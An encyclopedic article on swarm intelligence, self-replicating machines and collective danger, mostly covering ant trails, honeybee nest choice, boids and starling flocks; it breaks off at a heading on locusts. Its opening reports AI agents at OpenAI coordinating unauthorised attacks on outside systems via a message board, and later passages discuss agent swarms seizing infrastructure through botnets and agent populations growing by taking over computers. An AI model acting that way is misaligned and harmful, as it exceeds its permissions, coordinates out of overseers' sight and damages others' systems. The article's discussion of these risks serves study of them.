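# Swarm intelligence, self-replicating agents and the risk of collective harm

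## Swarms, copying and the question of collective danger

Swarm intelligence is the ability of a large group to do things that no member could do alone, even though each member responds only to what is near it and no leader directs the group. Termites build their mounds this way, and ants carry home prey too heavy for any one of them. Biologists study how insects, fish and birds do this. Since the late 1980s, engineers have tried to get the same effect from robots and computer programs.

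The idea of self-replicating machines is older and has a separate history going back to the 1940s. Combining the two ideas raises the worry that units that copy themselves and then link up might gain abilities nobody designed or tested, and that the group might do harm even though each unit looks harmless when inspected alone. It was mostly novelists and essayists who worried about this until 2026, when AI agents inside the company OpenAI set up a message board and used it to coordinate unauthorised attacks on outside systems. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, cite that incident among the reasons for their mathematical theory of how populations of such agents might grow.

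### The basic terms

A swarm is a large group of units that coordinate mainly through local interactions, without a central controller. When ants move a large prey, for example, each ant grips it and pulls in its own direction. Şahin (2005) explains in *Swarm Robotics* that these seemingly random pulls combine through the prey's body into a single force, so the ants coordinate through the prey itself. The minimum size of a swarm is a matter of judgment. Şahin declined to set one but guessed that most people would accept 10 to 20 units.

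Under a local rule, a unit responds only to its neighbours or immediate surroundings. For example, a fish turns when the few fish nearest to it turn.

Local rules can produce self-organisation, a pattern across the whole group that arises solely from interactions among its parts. For example, an ant that finds food leaves scent on the way home, other ants follow the scent and add their own, and the trail grows stronger the more ants use it. This is positive feedback, in which an effect strengthens its own cause. It stops when the food runs out. Şahin notes that self-organising systems in biology depend on both positive feedback and something that stops it.

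A unit self-replicates when it produces another working unit that can itself produce more. A car factory does not self-replicate, because the cars it makes cannot make anything. A computer worm is a program that self-replicates by copying itself from one machine to another, where each copy does the same.

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out with software tools and reads the result. An agent repairing code might run the tests, read the error message, edit a file and run the tests again. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei describes a very capable version that works by itself on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks and asks for clarification much as a good employee would. Amodei runs Anthropic, which builds such systems.

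An instance is one running copy of an AI model, with its own task and context. If a thousand people ask the same model questions at once, a thousand instances are running.

AI systems are harder to count than ants. Crawley and Tanaka count a system as a new member of a population only once it is active and able to help add further members. An unused copy of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) on a stolen server does not add to the count, and neither does moving or restarting an existing member. A controller and its subagents count as one unit if they act as one. A population can also grow without copying, when its members recruit a system that somebody else had already started.

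### A term from robotics

Gerardo Beni and Jing Wang introduced the phrase "swarm intelligence" in 1989, at a workshop on robots and biological systems in Tuscany. Martinoli also credits Suzanne Hackwood in *Collective Complexity out of Individual Simplicity*. Beni and Wang were describing cellular robotic systems, in which autonomous robots cooperate on a collective task although none is intelligent and no two share a clock. They defined intelligence narrowly and tied it to unpredictability. A group of robots was intelligent if it produced order that an observer had no practical way to compute beforehand.

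The phrase soon spread beyond robotics. Martinoli recounts that a 1999 book by Eric Bonabeau, Marco Dorigo and Guy Theraulaz stretched it to cover any algorithm or problem-solving device inspired by social insects and other animal societies. Şahin, who reports that Beni had coined it as a "buzz word", thought it had lost so much of its original meaning that robot builders needed a replacement. They settled on "swarm robotics", which he defined as the study of how to design large numbers of relatively simple, physically embodied agents so that a desired collective behaviour emerges from their local interactions. Roboticists have struggled to get any useful group behaviour at all, whereas the worry about collective danger concerns behaviour that emerges in the same way but that nobody wanted.

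AI agents only partly meet Şahin's criteria for a swarm. They have no bodies. They are also far from simple, but he measured simplicity against the task, so capable units still qualify if the job is beyond any one of them. They fit his locality criterion less well. He wanted robots to sense and signal only over short distances because he expected any channel that reaches the whole group to stop working as the group grows, and a message board open to every agent is such a channel. However, the board also resembles a scent trail, since both are cases of stigmergy, or coordination through marks left in a shared environment. Şahin offered his criteria as yardsticks for how far the word "swarm" applies, and it applies to a fair degree to agents on a message board.

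Everyday usage is even looser. Axios' *The bot population bomb* (2026) used "swarms" to mean little more than "a great many" when it forecast swarms of AI agents defending computer systems against other agents.

### Many units, copying units, coordinating units

A group can be large without its members copying themselves or coordinating. For example, when a thousand instances of a model answer a thousand strangers, no instance has started any of the others or has information about what they are doing.

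Copying and coordination can also happen separately. The clearest case is the amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*, which does them at different times. While food is plentiful, its cells feed and multiply, and biologists see no sign of coordination among them. When the food runs out, the starving cells begin to release pulses of a chemical called cAMP, one every 5 to 10 minutes. A cell that a pulse reaches responds with a larger pulse of its own. This is positive feedback again, but it is limited because the cells' receptors stop responding when the cAMP concentration gets high. Waves of cAMP spread outwards in spirals and guide the cells towards the centre, where they stick together. Typically, 10,000 to 100,000 of them form a slug that crawls off as one body and later produces spores.

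AI agents can coordinate in large numbers without copying themselves. In 2026 OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Groups of agents worked in parallel and pooled what they found, and the company decided how many agents to run.

### Lem, Joy and Crichton

Fiction combined copying with coordination well before engineers had a name for either kind of swarm. In Stanisław Lem's novel *The Invincible* (1964), a spaceship lands on a distant planet to find out what happened to its sister ship. The crew finds clouds of tiny metal "flies", the descendants of automata that alien visitors left behind millions of years earlier. Hayles explains in *Stanisław Lem's Prescient Vision of Artificial Life* that the automata evolved because they could manufacture themselves with modifications. They ran on sunlight, which favoured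 small bodies that needed little energy. The small automata beat their larger rivals by swarming, though none of them had great intellect.

A single fly or a handful is harmless, but a cloud of them generates an electromagnetic field strong enough to wipe a person's memory, and it leaves members of the crew as helpless as infants. The cloud reacts to threats, without a plan or hatred of anyone. Hayles, a literary scholar, thinks later research supports Lem, since simulations of fish and birds produce complex group behaviour from a few simple rules. Those simulations support his picture of coordination, but not his account of the flies' evolution or their electromagnetic weapon.

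Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, argued in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines differ from earlier dangerous technologies because they can replicate. A bomb explodes once, he wrote, but "one bot can become many, and quickly get out of control". His worst case was "gray goo", a scenario from the engineer K. Eric Drexler in which tiny replicators outcompete living things and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. The replicators in this scenario never cooperate, and the total damage is what one of them consumes multiplied by their enormous number.

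Joy had worked on computer networks for 25 years and thought replication there was a comparatively mild problem, which was a reasonable judgement in 2000. He believed it could at worst disable a machine or take down a network, while replicators in the physical world could do far more damage.

Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) turned the fear into a thriller, and Reason's *Be Afraid* (2002) treated it as a fictional version of Joy's essay, though the novel adds a good deal that Joy left out. A cloud of microscopic robots escapes from a laboratory in the Nevada desert, reproduces, learns from experience and hunts. Later it imitates the shapes of people, and another strain lives inside human hosts and steers their decisions. The swarm has the coordination that gray goo lacks. But *Prey* is a less clear example than Lem's of harmless parts making a harmful whole, because Crichton's engineers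 had programmed the cloud as a predator. A reader could fairly blame the company, since the engineers had also removed the components that would have limited the cloud, as IEEE Spectrum's review *When Robots Turn Deadly* observed, and they kept building more robots after the trouble started.

The physicist Freeman Dyson objected that such a swarm could not chase anyone. *Dyson On Grey Goo, Bioterrorism, and Censorship*, by Phronesis, summarises his review on the website Slashdot. Dyson argued that robots the size of red blood cells could travel at no more than 2 millimetres per second, several hundred times slower than a person walks, and could collect at most 20 nanowatts from sunlight, too little for what they do in the novel. He still thought the novel's message was important. His calculations are a good argument against small flying machines but not against software, which doesn't have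 to move through air.

The worry now is about software. Crawley and Tanaka report that in September 2026 Amodei warned of a swarm of AI agents taking over internet infrastructure through persistent botnets (networks of hijacked computers). Joy had expected replication to do the least damage in computer networks.

### The argument in five premises

Taken apart, the case for collective danger rests on five claims.

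1. Simple units can have, as a group, abilities that none of them has alone.
2. Engineered units can copy themselves.
3. Linking the copies adds ability.
4. A population of copies can sustain its own growth.
5. The group's behaviour can harm people although no unit would.

If a single system met all five conditions, it could become dangerous even if none of its units were dangerous on their own, and a laboratory that tested the units one at a time would get no warning.

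Few would dispute that a group can do things its members cannot do alone, as when ants together drag prey too heavy for one of them. Software can also copy itself, as computer worms already do. It is much harder to establish what a robot or an AI agent would need in order to copy itself.

The claim about linking is more specific than the one about group abilities. Ants show that some groups gain from being together, but not that a thousand copies of a particular program will. Copies share blind spots, so they are prone to correlated error, the tendency to make the same mistake at the same time, and a thousand of them may do no better than one. The effect of linking therefore has to be measured for each task. Şahin cites an experiment by Sugawara and colleagues in which simple robots signalled to each other when they found an object. When the objects were unevenly scattered, the group's performance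 rose faster than the number of robots. Crawley and Tanaka cite a study in which coordinated teams of AI agents beat a single agent at exploiting software flaws.

A population of agents keeps growing only if it adds agents faster than it loses them. Agents use up their computing budgets, lose access to the machines they run on, or get caught and switched off. If 100 agents add 10 new ones in a day and lose 20, the population shrinks even though all 10 were copied successfully. Crawley and Tanaka's model describes conditions under which additions would outpace losses, but they do not claim to know whether any existing population of agents is near those conditions.

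The remaining part of the premise is harm, and the word "would" covers two cases. A unit may be unable to do the harmful thing alone, like one of Lem's flies, or it may be able to but not do it until others are present. The bacterium *Vibrio fischeri* gives off light only when its population reaches a critical size, so someone who examined a few cells in a dish might conclude that the species does not glow. Under the premise, a dangerous behaviour could go unnoticed in the same way.

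None of these five claims implies any of the others. An ant colony has group abilities, but nobody engineered its members, and a worker ant does not copy itself. An ordinary computer worm copies itself, and for a time its population may grow faster than people can clean their machines, but ten thousand copies can do nothing cleverer than one can. Neither comes near satisfying all five. Bacteria come closer, because they multiply unaided and Şahin quotes a finding that a colony can resist antibiotics far better than the same bacteria floating separately. But they are not engineered, and many of the harmful ones are harmful individually. Of the cases above, only Lem's fictional flies satisfy all five.

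Although the premises are logically independent, the truth of one can make another more likely. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, agents that cooperate are more likely to succeed in taking over further computers, and their chances improve as their numbers rise. This produces a critical population size, above which the population grows and below which it shrinks. Agents that work separately have no such threshold, because doubling their number doubles both additions and losses. Reliably preventing the copies from communicating would therefore make the premise about linking false and remove the threshold. It would not stop agents that could each spread well enough alone.

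## How ants and bees reach decisions together

Most of the evidence that a group can do what its members cannot comes from social insects, the swarms biologists have studied in most detail. Researchers know which signals produce a few of the insects' collective decisions, and how the same signals can lead a colony to make serious mistakes.

Insect colonies function without a shared mind. An ant has about 20 elementary behaviours, and which one it performs depends on what it encounters. Early naturalists assumed that a queen collected information from her colony and gave the workers orders, and as late as the 1980s two biologists argued that a paper-wasp queen set her workers' pace. Garnier, Gautrais and Theraulaz (2007), in *The biological principles of swarm intelligence*, report that later research refuted this. They also cite Crichton's novel *Prey*, whose robots share a mind that anticipates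 events, as a revival of the old idea of a "spirit of the hive".

### Coordination through the work itself

African termites that are completely blind and a millimetre or two long build mounds up to 6 metres high. Until the 1950s, biologists had two accounts of how insects do such things, and neither explained much. Some biologists, including the American entomologist William Morton Wheeler, treated the colony as an organism with laws of its own. The French biologist Étienne Rabaud held that each insect works as if it were alone and that the collective result is a side effect.

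Theraulaz and Bonabeau describe in *A Brief History of Stigmergy* how Pierre-Paul Grassé explained in 1959 how termites coordinate their building. He had watched them repair damaged nests. They seemed to ignore each other, as Rabaud would have predicted, but they responded to the nest itself. When a worker adds a pellet of earth, the structure changes shape, and the new shape prompts the next worker to add something else. Grassé called this stigmergy, from the Greek words for sting and work.

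Termites of the genus *Macrotermes* start by dropping pellets at random. The pellets contain a pheromone, a chemical that members of the same species respond to, and the scent attracts termites carrying more pellets. Once a heap happens to reach a critical size, it grows into a pillar. If there are too few builders, the scent fades between visits and no heap grows large enough to become a pillar. Bonabeau, Theraulaz and colleagues (1997), in *Self-organization in social insects*, point out that adding termites is enough to make pillars appear, even if no termite changes its behaviour.

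Stigmergy also works for an insect on its own and requires little foresight, as an experiment on the solitary wasp *Paralastor* shows. The wasp builds a mud funnel over its nest entrance in five stages, and the finished form of each stage triggers the next. In 1978 Smith made a round hole in the neck of a funnel after the wasp had completed the third stage. The hole resembled the bare nest entrance that normally triggers the first stage. The wasp examined the damage several times, then built a second funnel on top of the first.

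### The double bridge

Ant trails are easier to experiment on than termite mounds. Around 1990, Simon Goss, Jean-Louis Deneubourg and their colleagues used bridges to connect nests of the Argentine ant, *Linepithema humile*, to a food source. Each bridge split into two branches that later rejoined, and the researchers counted the ants on each branch.

When the branches were equally long, the ants used both at first. After some oscillation, most ants ended up on the same branch. The ants favored each branch in about half the trials. Dorigo, Di Caro and Gambardella, in *Ant Algorithms for Discrete Optimization*, explain the outcome by chance and positive feedback. With no scent on the bridge, the first ants choose at random, and a few more of them take, say, the upper branch. The extra scent they leave there attracts more ants, which add more scent, until most ants use that branch.

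Goss, Aron and Deneubourg (1989), in *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*, made one branch twice as long as the other. In most of the 14 trials the colony settled on the shorter branch, though no ant had compared the two. The ants that take the short branch out and back return first, so at that moment it has more scent on it, and the next ants to leave the nest tend to follow it. This early advantage usually outweighs the random differences that decide the outcome when the branches are equal.

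A single ant can find a route to the food and back, but in these experiments only the colony finds the shorter of two routes.

### A formula for the next ant

The researchers described the choice with a formula. If A ants have already crossed by one branch and B ants by the other, the probability that the next ant takes branch A is

P(A) = (k + A)ⁿ / [(k + A)ⁿ + (k + B)ⁿ]

The number k determines how much traffic it takes before scent affects the choice. While A and B are small compared with k, the ants are about equally likely to take either branch. The exponent n determines how strongly they favour the branch with more scent. Dorigo and colleagues report that simulations matched the real ants when k was about 20 and n about 2.

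Suppose that 30 ants have taken branch A and 20 have taken branch B. The next ant takes A with probability 50² / (50² + 40²), or 0.61. Once 60 ants have taken A and 20 have taken B, the probability is 80² / (80² + 40²), or 0.80.

A lead grows if the next ant's chance of taking the leading branch is higher than that branch's share of the traffic so far. The table compares the two for k = 20.

| Past crossings, A and B | A's share so far | Chance of A if n = 1 | Chance of A if n = 2 |
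|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 30 and 20 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 60 and 20 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 300 and 100 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.88 |

With n = 2, a lead of three ants to two usually disappears. After around 40 crossings in total (in general, 2k / (n − 1)), a lead tends to grow. With n = 1, the chance that the next ant takes the leading branch always stays below that branch's share of past crossings, and the colony never settles on one branch.

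For years biologists took this as evidence that each ant responds disproportionately to scent. Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues tested this in *Individual rules for trail pattern formation in Argentine ants (Linepithema humile)* (2012) by filming ants in an empty arena and analysing 600,000 tracked movements. They could not measure the scent directly, so they assumed the amount at each spot was proportional to the number of ants that had passed over it. They found that an ant turned towards the stronger side by an angle proportional to (L − R) / (L + R), where L and R are the amounts of scent to its left and right. This is a proportional response, comparable to n = 1.

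The ants' unsteady walking makes their choice at the bridge sharper. An ant near a fork steers slightly towards the branch with more scent, and its random deviations spread the points where it might arrive in a bell curve around that line. Because the curve is tallest in the middle, moving its centre slightly to one side of the fork shifts a large part of the curve to that side. A slight bias in steering therefore produces a larger bias in the choice of branch. When Perna and colleagues simulated ants with only this steering rule and these random deviations, about 70% of them ended up on one branch. The exponent of 2 is a property of ants at a fork, so nobody could have found it by testing an ant's response to scent alone.

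### Locked trails and ant mills

The same feedback that leads ants to the short branch can also keep them on the long one. In 18 further trials, the ants had only the long branch for the first 30 minutes, and then the researchers opened the short one. *Inspiration for optimization from social insect behaviour* (Bonabeau, Dorigo and Theraulaz, 2000) shows that the ants kept using the long branch. If 200 ants have crossed the long branch and none the short one, the formula gives the next ant a probability of 220² / (220² + 20²), or 0.99, of taking the long branch. The few ants that try the short branch leave too little scent to attract others.

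Evaporation is too slow in Argentine ants to free the colony from an old trail, though in principle the trail would fade unless ants kept renewing it. Dorigo and colleagues treat the loss over an hour-long experiment as negligible, and the formula above omits it. Over longer periods, evaporation does improve the trails that Argentine ants lay between their nests. As *An Exploration of the Social Brain Hypothesis in Insects* explains, the first network contains many redundant connections. A roundabout route takes longer to walk, so ants use it less often and its scent disappears first.

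A scent trail that evaporates faster takes more ants to maintain, and a small colony may not have enough. Computer scientists did not face this limit when they turned trail-following into a method for finding short routes through many cities. They made the artificial scent evaporate faster than is biologically plausible so that the program would not settle too early on a mediocre route.

Some ants have other ways to avoid getting stuck on a worse route. A black garden ant (*Lasius niger*) halfway along a detour often notices that it is walking almost at right angles to where it wants to go, and turns back. This sense of direction, combined with the trail, reliably leads colonies of that species to the short branch. Crowding also helps, because a busy food source discourages further visitors. *Negative feedback enables fast and flexible collective decision-making in ants* found that this negative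 feedback lets a colony quickly move most of its foragers to a better food source that appears later, even if the old trail does not decay.

Argentine ants stick to established trails less rigidly in the field than in the bridge experiments. In *Ants evade harmful food by active abandonment*, researchers let them establish trails to sugar water, then replaced it at one site with sugar water containing boric acid, a slow poison that ants readily eat. The ants abandoned that trail. The bridge experiments therefore show the effects of trail-following when nothing counteracts it, which is usually not the case in a wild colony.

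Army ants sometimes get trapped walking in a circle, and can keep going until they die of exhaustion. They are nearly blind and stay together by following the scent and touch of the ants in front, which normally brings them home with prey. But if some of them lose contact with the main column and the leaders cross their own track, they may follow it round in a circle. Each lap adds scent, which holds the ants more firmly on the circle. In 1921 the naturalist William Beebe described one of these ant mills that was about 370 metres around, and each ant took two and a half hours to complete a lap.

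### How a honeybee swarm chooses a home

Honeybees also choose by positive feedback, but their signals fade quickly, and they have a signal for cancelling support. In spring a colony splits, and the old queen leaves with thousands of workers. They hang in a cluster, typically from a branch, while scouts search the surroundings for a cavity to live in.

A scout that finds a promising site flies back and performs a waggle dance on the surface of the cluster. The dance indicates the site's direction and distance, and she dances more intensely for a better site. Other scouts follow the dance, inspect the site and may come back to dance for it too. Hardly any bee compares the options, since most bees in the colony never visit any site and most of those that do visit only one, according to *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams*.

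A scout also dances less for her site each time she returns from it, until she stops altogether, however good the site is. A scout back from an excellent site starts with a longer dance, so she recruits more bees before she stops. A mediocre site can take an early lead if it is found first, but it needs a steady supply of new supporters to stay ahead. In this respect the dance works like a pheromone trail that evaporates quickly.

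A bee gives a stop signal by butting her head against a dancer and beeping briefly. Foraging bees use it too, for instance against dancers advertising a food source where the sender has just been attacked. A single stop signal makes a dancer pause briefly and only rarely ends the dance, but the effects add up, according to *Responsiveness to inhibitory signals changes as a function of colony size*. A scout who receives several stop signals abandons her site and is free to follow another dance.

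Honeybee scouts choose a nest site by quorum. Once enough of them have gathered at one site, they return to the cluster and prepare the others for take-off, even if a few bees are still dancing for other sites. *Temnothorax* ants, which live in small cavities, use a similar threshold when they move to a new nest. At first, a scout slowly leads one nestmate at a time to the new site. When enough ants are there, the scouts start carrying nestmates instead, which is faster and soon commits the colony to the site.

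### How stop signals break a tie

In a study published in *Science* in 2012, Thomas Seeley and colleagues offered a honeybee swarm two identical nest boxes and marked the scouts visiting each box with a different colour of paint. The stop signals that a dancer received came mostly from scouts marked at the other box. Biologists call this cross-inhibition, because the supporters of each option suppress the supporters of the other. After the swarm had reached its decision, scouts gave stop signals to dancers for both boxes, which probably helped to quieten the bees before the flight.

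Mutual suppression can break a tie, even though both sides do it, because the bees it frees are more likely to join the larger camp. Suppose that 60 scouts favour box A and 40 favour box B. When the camps meet, each loses the same number of supporters, say six, because the larger camp sends more signals but also has more bees to receive them. That leaves 54 against 34, with 12 bees uncommitted. Those 12 follow whichever dance they meet, and A has more dancers, so about seven join A and five join B. A now has 61 supporters and B has 39, so A's lead has grown from 20 to 22 although the boxes are identical.

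Without stop signals, bees leave the group supporting each nest box in proportion to its size, and dances recruit them back in the same proportion, so the larger group's lead doesn't change. Scouts that find the boxes on their own split evenly between them, which moves the groups back towards equal size.

The standard model, which *A Design Pattern for Decentralised Decision Making* sets out, makes the argument exact. Let A and B be the shares of scouts committed to each of two equally good sites, and U the share that is uncommitted. Then

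dA/dt = γU − αA + ρUA − σAB

The terms stand for discovery, abandonment, recruitment by dancing and loss to stop signals. The equation for B has the same form. Subtracting it from the equation for A cancels the discovery and stop-signal terms, so the lead A − B changes at the rate (ρU − α)(A − B). This lead grows when ρU is greater than α, meaning there are enough uncommitted bees to recruit. Stop signals matter because they keep U high. If they are too weak, nearly all the scouts stay committed to one site or the other and the draw persists.

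Seeley's team observed the signals but did not remove them from a living swarm, so the evidence that they break ties in practice comes from the model. In *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, the modelled swarm can also stay undecided between two equally poor sites, which leaves time for a better one to turn up, but it picks one when both sites are equally good.

### Who does which job

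Colonies also have to distribute their workers among tasks, and they can do much of this with a simple threshold rule. Workers differ in how strong a stimulus has to be before they respond to it. Those with a low threshold for a job start early, and their work reduces the stimulus, so the others never begin. If the early workers can't keep up, the stimulus grows until it passes the thresholds of workers that normally do something else, so a forager may become a nurse. Bonabeau, Dorigo and Theraulaz describe a truck factory that applied this rule. Each paint booth specialised in one colour and switched, at some cost, only when demand for another became strong enough.

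### Ants and people with the same puzzle

Few species face the same problems, so it is hard to compare whether being in a group makes individuals of different species better at solving them. Ants and people are a rare exception, because both work in groups to carry loads much larger than themselves. In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, published in December 2024, Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues had ants and people move a T-shaped load through a maze of three chambers connected by two narrow slits, with versions sized for each species. Getting the load through both slits takes some turning and backing up, much like moving a piano through a flat.

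The ants were longhorn crazy ants, which mistook the load for food. They worked alone, in groups of about 7 or in groups of about 80. People worked alone, in groups of 6 to 9 or in a group of 26. To mimic the way ants grip a load, the people pulled on handles, which were fitted with force meters. In some trials the researchers did not let the human groups speak or gesture and had them wear masks and sunglasses.

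Large groups of ants did clearly better than small groups or single ants. They kept the load moving in one direction for longer, which served as a kind of short-term memory and stopped them from repeating the same mistake. People could grasp the puzzle as a whole, which no ant could do, and a single person still found it easier than a large group of ants did, Ofer Feinerman, the head of the laboratory, told Nautilus for *The Collective Power of Ants*. Unlike ants, however, people did not benefit from working in groups. The Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* reports that groups that could talk did about as well as their average member. Groups that could not communicate did worse than individuals because they chose the most obvious move, which was the easiest to agree on without words.

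The experiment used one puzzle and one species of ant, and the puzzle suited the ants' way of coordinating because each ant could feel through the load what the others were doing. The ants also started from a low level, so they had a lot of room to improve. Still, the result is good evidence that capable individuals do not automatically make a more capable group.

### What evolution supplied

Feinerman attributed the ants' success to kinship. Nestmates are sisters with common interests, he said in remarks reported by SciTechDaily, and they cooperate far more than they compete. Most worker ants and bees leave no offspring. Their genes reach the next generation mainly through the queens and males that their colony raises, so a rule that helps the colony can spread even if a worker dies following it.

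Natural selection has also adjusted the details of how colonies organise themselves. Bonabeau, Theraulaz and colleagues stress in their 1997 review that self-organisation is not inherently useful or cooperative, and it also occurs in physical and chemical systems, where nothing benefits from it. Selection can change quantities such as a worker's response threshold or how quickly a trail scent evaporates. The right evaporation rate depends on colony size, for example, so the two may have evolved together. Colonies with badly matched values presumably left fewer descendants. If a robot or program follows the same rules with values its designer guessed, selection has not tuned those values.

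Natural selection does not remove every failure. Ant mills have persisted, presumably because trail-following helps ants so often that a rare disaster causes little selection against it.

Kinship explains cooperation less well in Argentine ants, the species used in the bridge experiments. Their colonies have many queens and merge into supercolonies of up to 100 million workers, according to *Experimental investigation of ant traffic under crowded conditions*. Two ants on the same trail may therefore be only distantly related. They still cooperate, probably using rules that evolved when their colonies were smaller and nestmates were more closely related.

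## How flocks and locust bands coordinate their movement

Birds in a flock have to coordinate by watching each other move, because they leave no scent trail and build nothing together. Programmers and physicists modelled how this might work about twenty years before anyone could measure the positions of birds in a large flock. For most of that time, the main evidence for the models was that the simulated movement looked right. Researchers have since tested the models on starlings and locusts. Locusts do not appear to match their neighbours' direction, which was a central assumption of the models.

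### Three rules for a simulated flock

The best-known model came from computer animation. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, wanted to show a flock on screen without scripting each bird's path. He programmed simulated birds, which he called boids, to follow three rules:

1. Separation: avoid colliding with nearby flockmates.
2. Alignment: match the speed and heading of nearby flockmates.
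3. Cohesion: stay close to nearby flockmates by steering towards the centre of the group they form.

These are the usual names today, for example in Lawlor's lecture notes *Boids*. Reynolds called the rules collision avoidance, velocity matching and flock centering.

The rules often conflict. Reynolds first averaged their outputs, which worked "pretty well" until a boid faced an obstacle. If one rule produced a left turn and another a right turn, the two cancelled out and the boid might fly straight into a wall. He then ranked the rules so that each boid uses the limited acceleration available at any moment to avoid collisions before anything else.

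In an early version of the simulation, every boid steered towards the centre of the whole flock, so boids scattered over a wide area all converged on the middle at once. When they responded only to nearby boids, they formed small flocks that merged into larger ones and could split to pass an obstacle. Film-makers soon adopted the method. The Archive of Digital Art lists *Batman Returns* (1992), with its simulated bats and penguins, as the first film to use it.

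Reynolds admitted that the validity of his simulations was hard to measure objectively. He thought the most significant evidence was that many viewers immediately recognised a flock, which tests an animation well but is weak evidence for a theory about birds. He also knew that a turn can cross a real flock three times faster than simple neighbour-to-neighbour copying would allow, given the birds' reaction times. The biologist Wayne Potts had suggested that birds see the turn approaching and time their own to match, like dancers in a chorus line.

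### Alignment and noise

In 1995 the physicists Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues wanted a model simple enough to analyse, so in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles* they dropped separation and cohesion and kept only alignment. Their particles move across a flat surface at the same constant speed. At every step, each particle adopts the average heading of all particles within a fixed distance, including itself, plus a random error, or noise.

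Suppose a particle with a heading of 0° has two neighbours with headings of 30° and 60°. The average of the three headings is 30°. If the error can be up to 20° either way, the particle's next heading will be between 10° and 50°.

Vicsek and colleagues measured agreement with an order parameter, a number between 0 and 1. To calculate it, draw each heading as an arrow of length 1 and average the arrows. The order parameter is the length of the resulting mean heading vector:

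φ = (1/N) √[(Σ cos θᵢ)² + (Σ sin θᵢ)²]

Here N is the number of particles and θᵢ is the heading of particle i. For headings of 0°, 30° and 60°, the cosines add up to 2.37 and the sines to 1.37, so φ = √(2.37² + 1.37²) / 3, or about 0.91. Headings of 0°, 120° and 240° cancel out, so φ = 0. A coordinated group can also have a low φ. In an ant mill, φ is close to 0 because ants on opposite sides of the circle walk in opposite directions.

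φ stayed close to 0 when the particles were sparse or the noise was high. When Vicsek's team lowered the noise or added particles past a threshold, φ rose steeply until nearly all the particles were moving in one direction. The rules did not specify which direction.

The threshold exists because noise scatters headings while averaging aligns them. Crowding strengthens the averaging because independent errors partly cancel. The average of 16 headings has a quarter of the typical error of one. Once neighbours agree slightly more than they would by chance, their next headings are closer to the shared direction, so agreement grows through positive feedback, as on an ant trail. Movement also helps, because particles carry their headings to new neighbours. *Phase transitions in swarming systems* (2009) attributes the spread of order across the entire group to this mixing.

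The particles can become ordered despite surprisingly large errors. At a density where each particle has, on average, just over one other within range, Vicsek and colleagues estimated that a very large group would become ordered if the errors stayed below about 83° either way.

Physicists have argued about how abrupt the change is. Vicsek's team reported that φ climbs steeply from zero without jumping. According to *Transient phases in the Vicsek model of flocking* (2018), later work showed that it does jump, much as vapour suddenly condenses into liquid. Yan (2024), in *Mechanism of the Nonequilibrium Phase Transition in Self-Propelled Particles with Alignment*, still described the nature of the transition as a challenge. Either way, a small change in density near the threshold can turn a disordered crowd into an ordered one without any change in the rule each particle follows. Biologists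 could look for this in animals.

### Measuring starlings

For *Interaction Ruling Animal Collective Behaviour Depends on Topological rather than Metric Distance* (2007), Ballerini, Cabibbo and colleagues photographed starlings at dusk over their roost outside Rome's Termini station. Cameras 25 metres apart took ten pictures a second, and software matched the birds in each pair of pictures to calculate their 3D positions. The team analysed ten flocks of up to 2,600 birds.

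Photographs don't show which neighbours a starling is responding to, so the researchers inferred this from the positions of neighbouring birds. A starling's nearest neighbour is seldom directly in front of or behind it. If the birds ignored each other, the nearest neighbour would be equally likely to be in any direction. The pattern weakens with each more distant neighbour and disappears at around the sixth or seventh, so the researchers concluded that each bird interacts with six or seven others on average.

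The researchers then tested whether a bird responds to every bird within a certain distance, as boids and Vicsek's particles do, or to a certain number of birds. They could distinguish the two because the flocks varied widely in density, with an average distance to the nearest neighbour of 0.68 metres in the densest flock and 1.51 metres in the sparsest. A fixed range that took in ten birds in the densest flock would have taken in only one in the sparsest. The number of neighbours each bird responded to stayed about the same from flock to flock, and the distance to the farthest of them was greater in sparser flocks.

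Responding to a fixed number of neighbours could help a flock survive an attack. When Ballerini and colleagues simulated a predator approaching 200 birds, flocks whose members did this most often stayed whole, while flocks whose members responded to all birds within a fixed range most often broke into five pieces. A bird that strays beyond a fixed range loses contact with the others, whereas a bird that responds to its nearest neighbours stays in contact however far away they are. The simulation assumed that birds align with each other, as in the Vicsek model, so it shows this advantage only for birds that align and does not test whether real birds do.

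Some of the same researchers then studied the distance over which changes in one bird's flight are related to changes in others'. In *Scale-free correlations in bird flocks*, Cavagna, Cimarelli and colleagues (2009) measured 24 flocks of 122 to 4,268 starlings. The birds' directions were closely aligned, with an average order parameter of 0.96, but high alignment is little evidence of how a flock reacts to danger. Birds that all followed one leader would be just as aligned, and if the leader missed a falcon, the flock would not respond to it.

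Cavagna's team subtracted the flock's average velocity from each bird's, which left only the bird's deviation from that average, such as flying slightly faster or more to the left. Birds close together deviated in similar ways, and the region over which they did so was about 35% as long as the flock. That is 3.5 metres in a flock 10 metres long and 28 metres in one 80 metres long. Physicists call such correlations scale-free because they have no fixed range.

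A starling interacts directly with about seven others, so its influence on more distant birds has to pass through the birds in between. Cavagna and colleagues compare this to the game of telephone, in which players whisper a message from one to the next. The message usually becomes garbled after a certain number of players, regardless of how many are playing, but they found no such limit in starling flocks. This finding is based on correlations, which alone do not prove that one bird influenced another. The review *Colloquium* (2017) describes stronger evidence from later measurements, which showed that one bird's turn spreads across the flock very quickly.

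The explanation for these correlations is still unclear. Cavagna and colleagues suggested that flocks might be near a critical point, like the threshold in Vicsek's model, where a group is most sensitive to disturbances. *Marginal speed confinement resolves the conflict between correlation and control* (2021), however, argues that starling flocks are too orderly to be near a standard critical point.

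### Locusts in a ring

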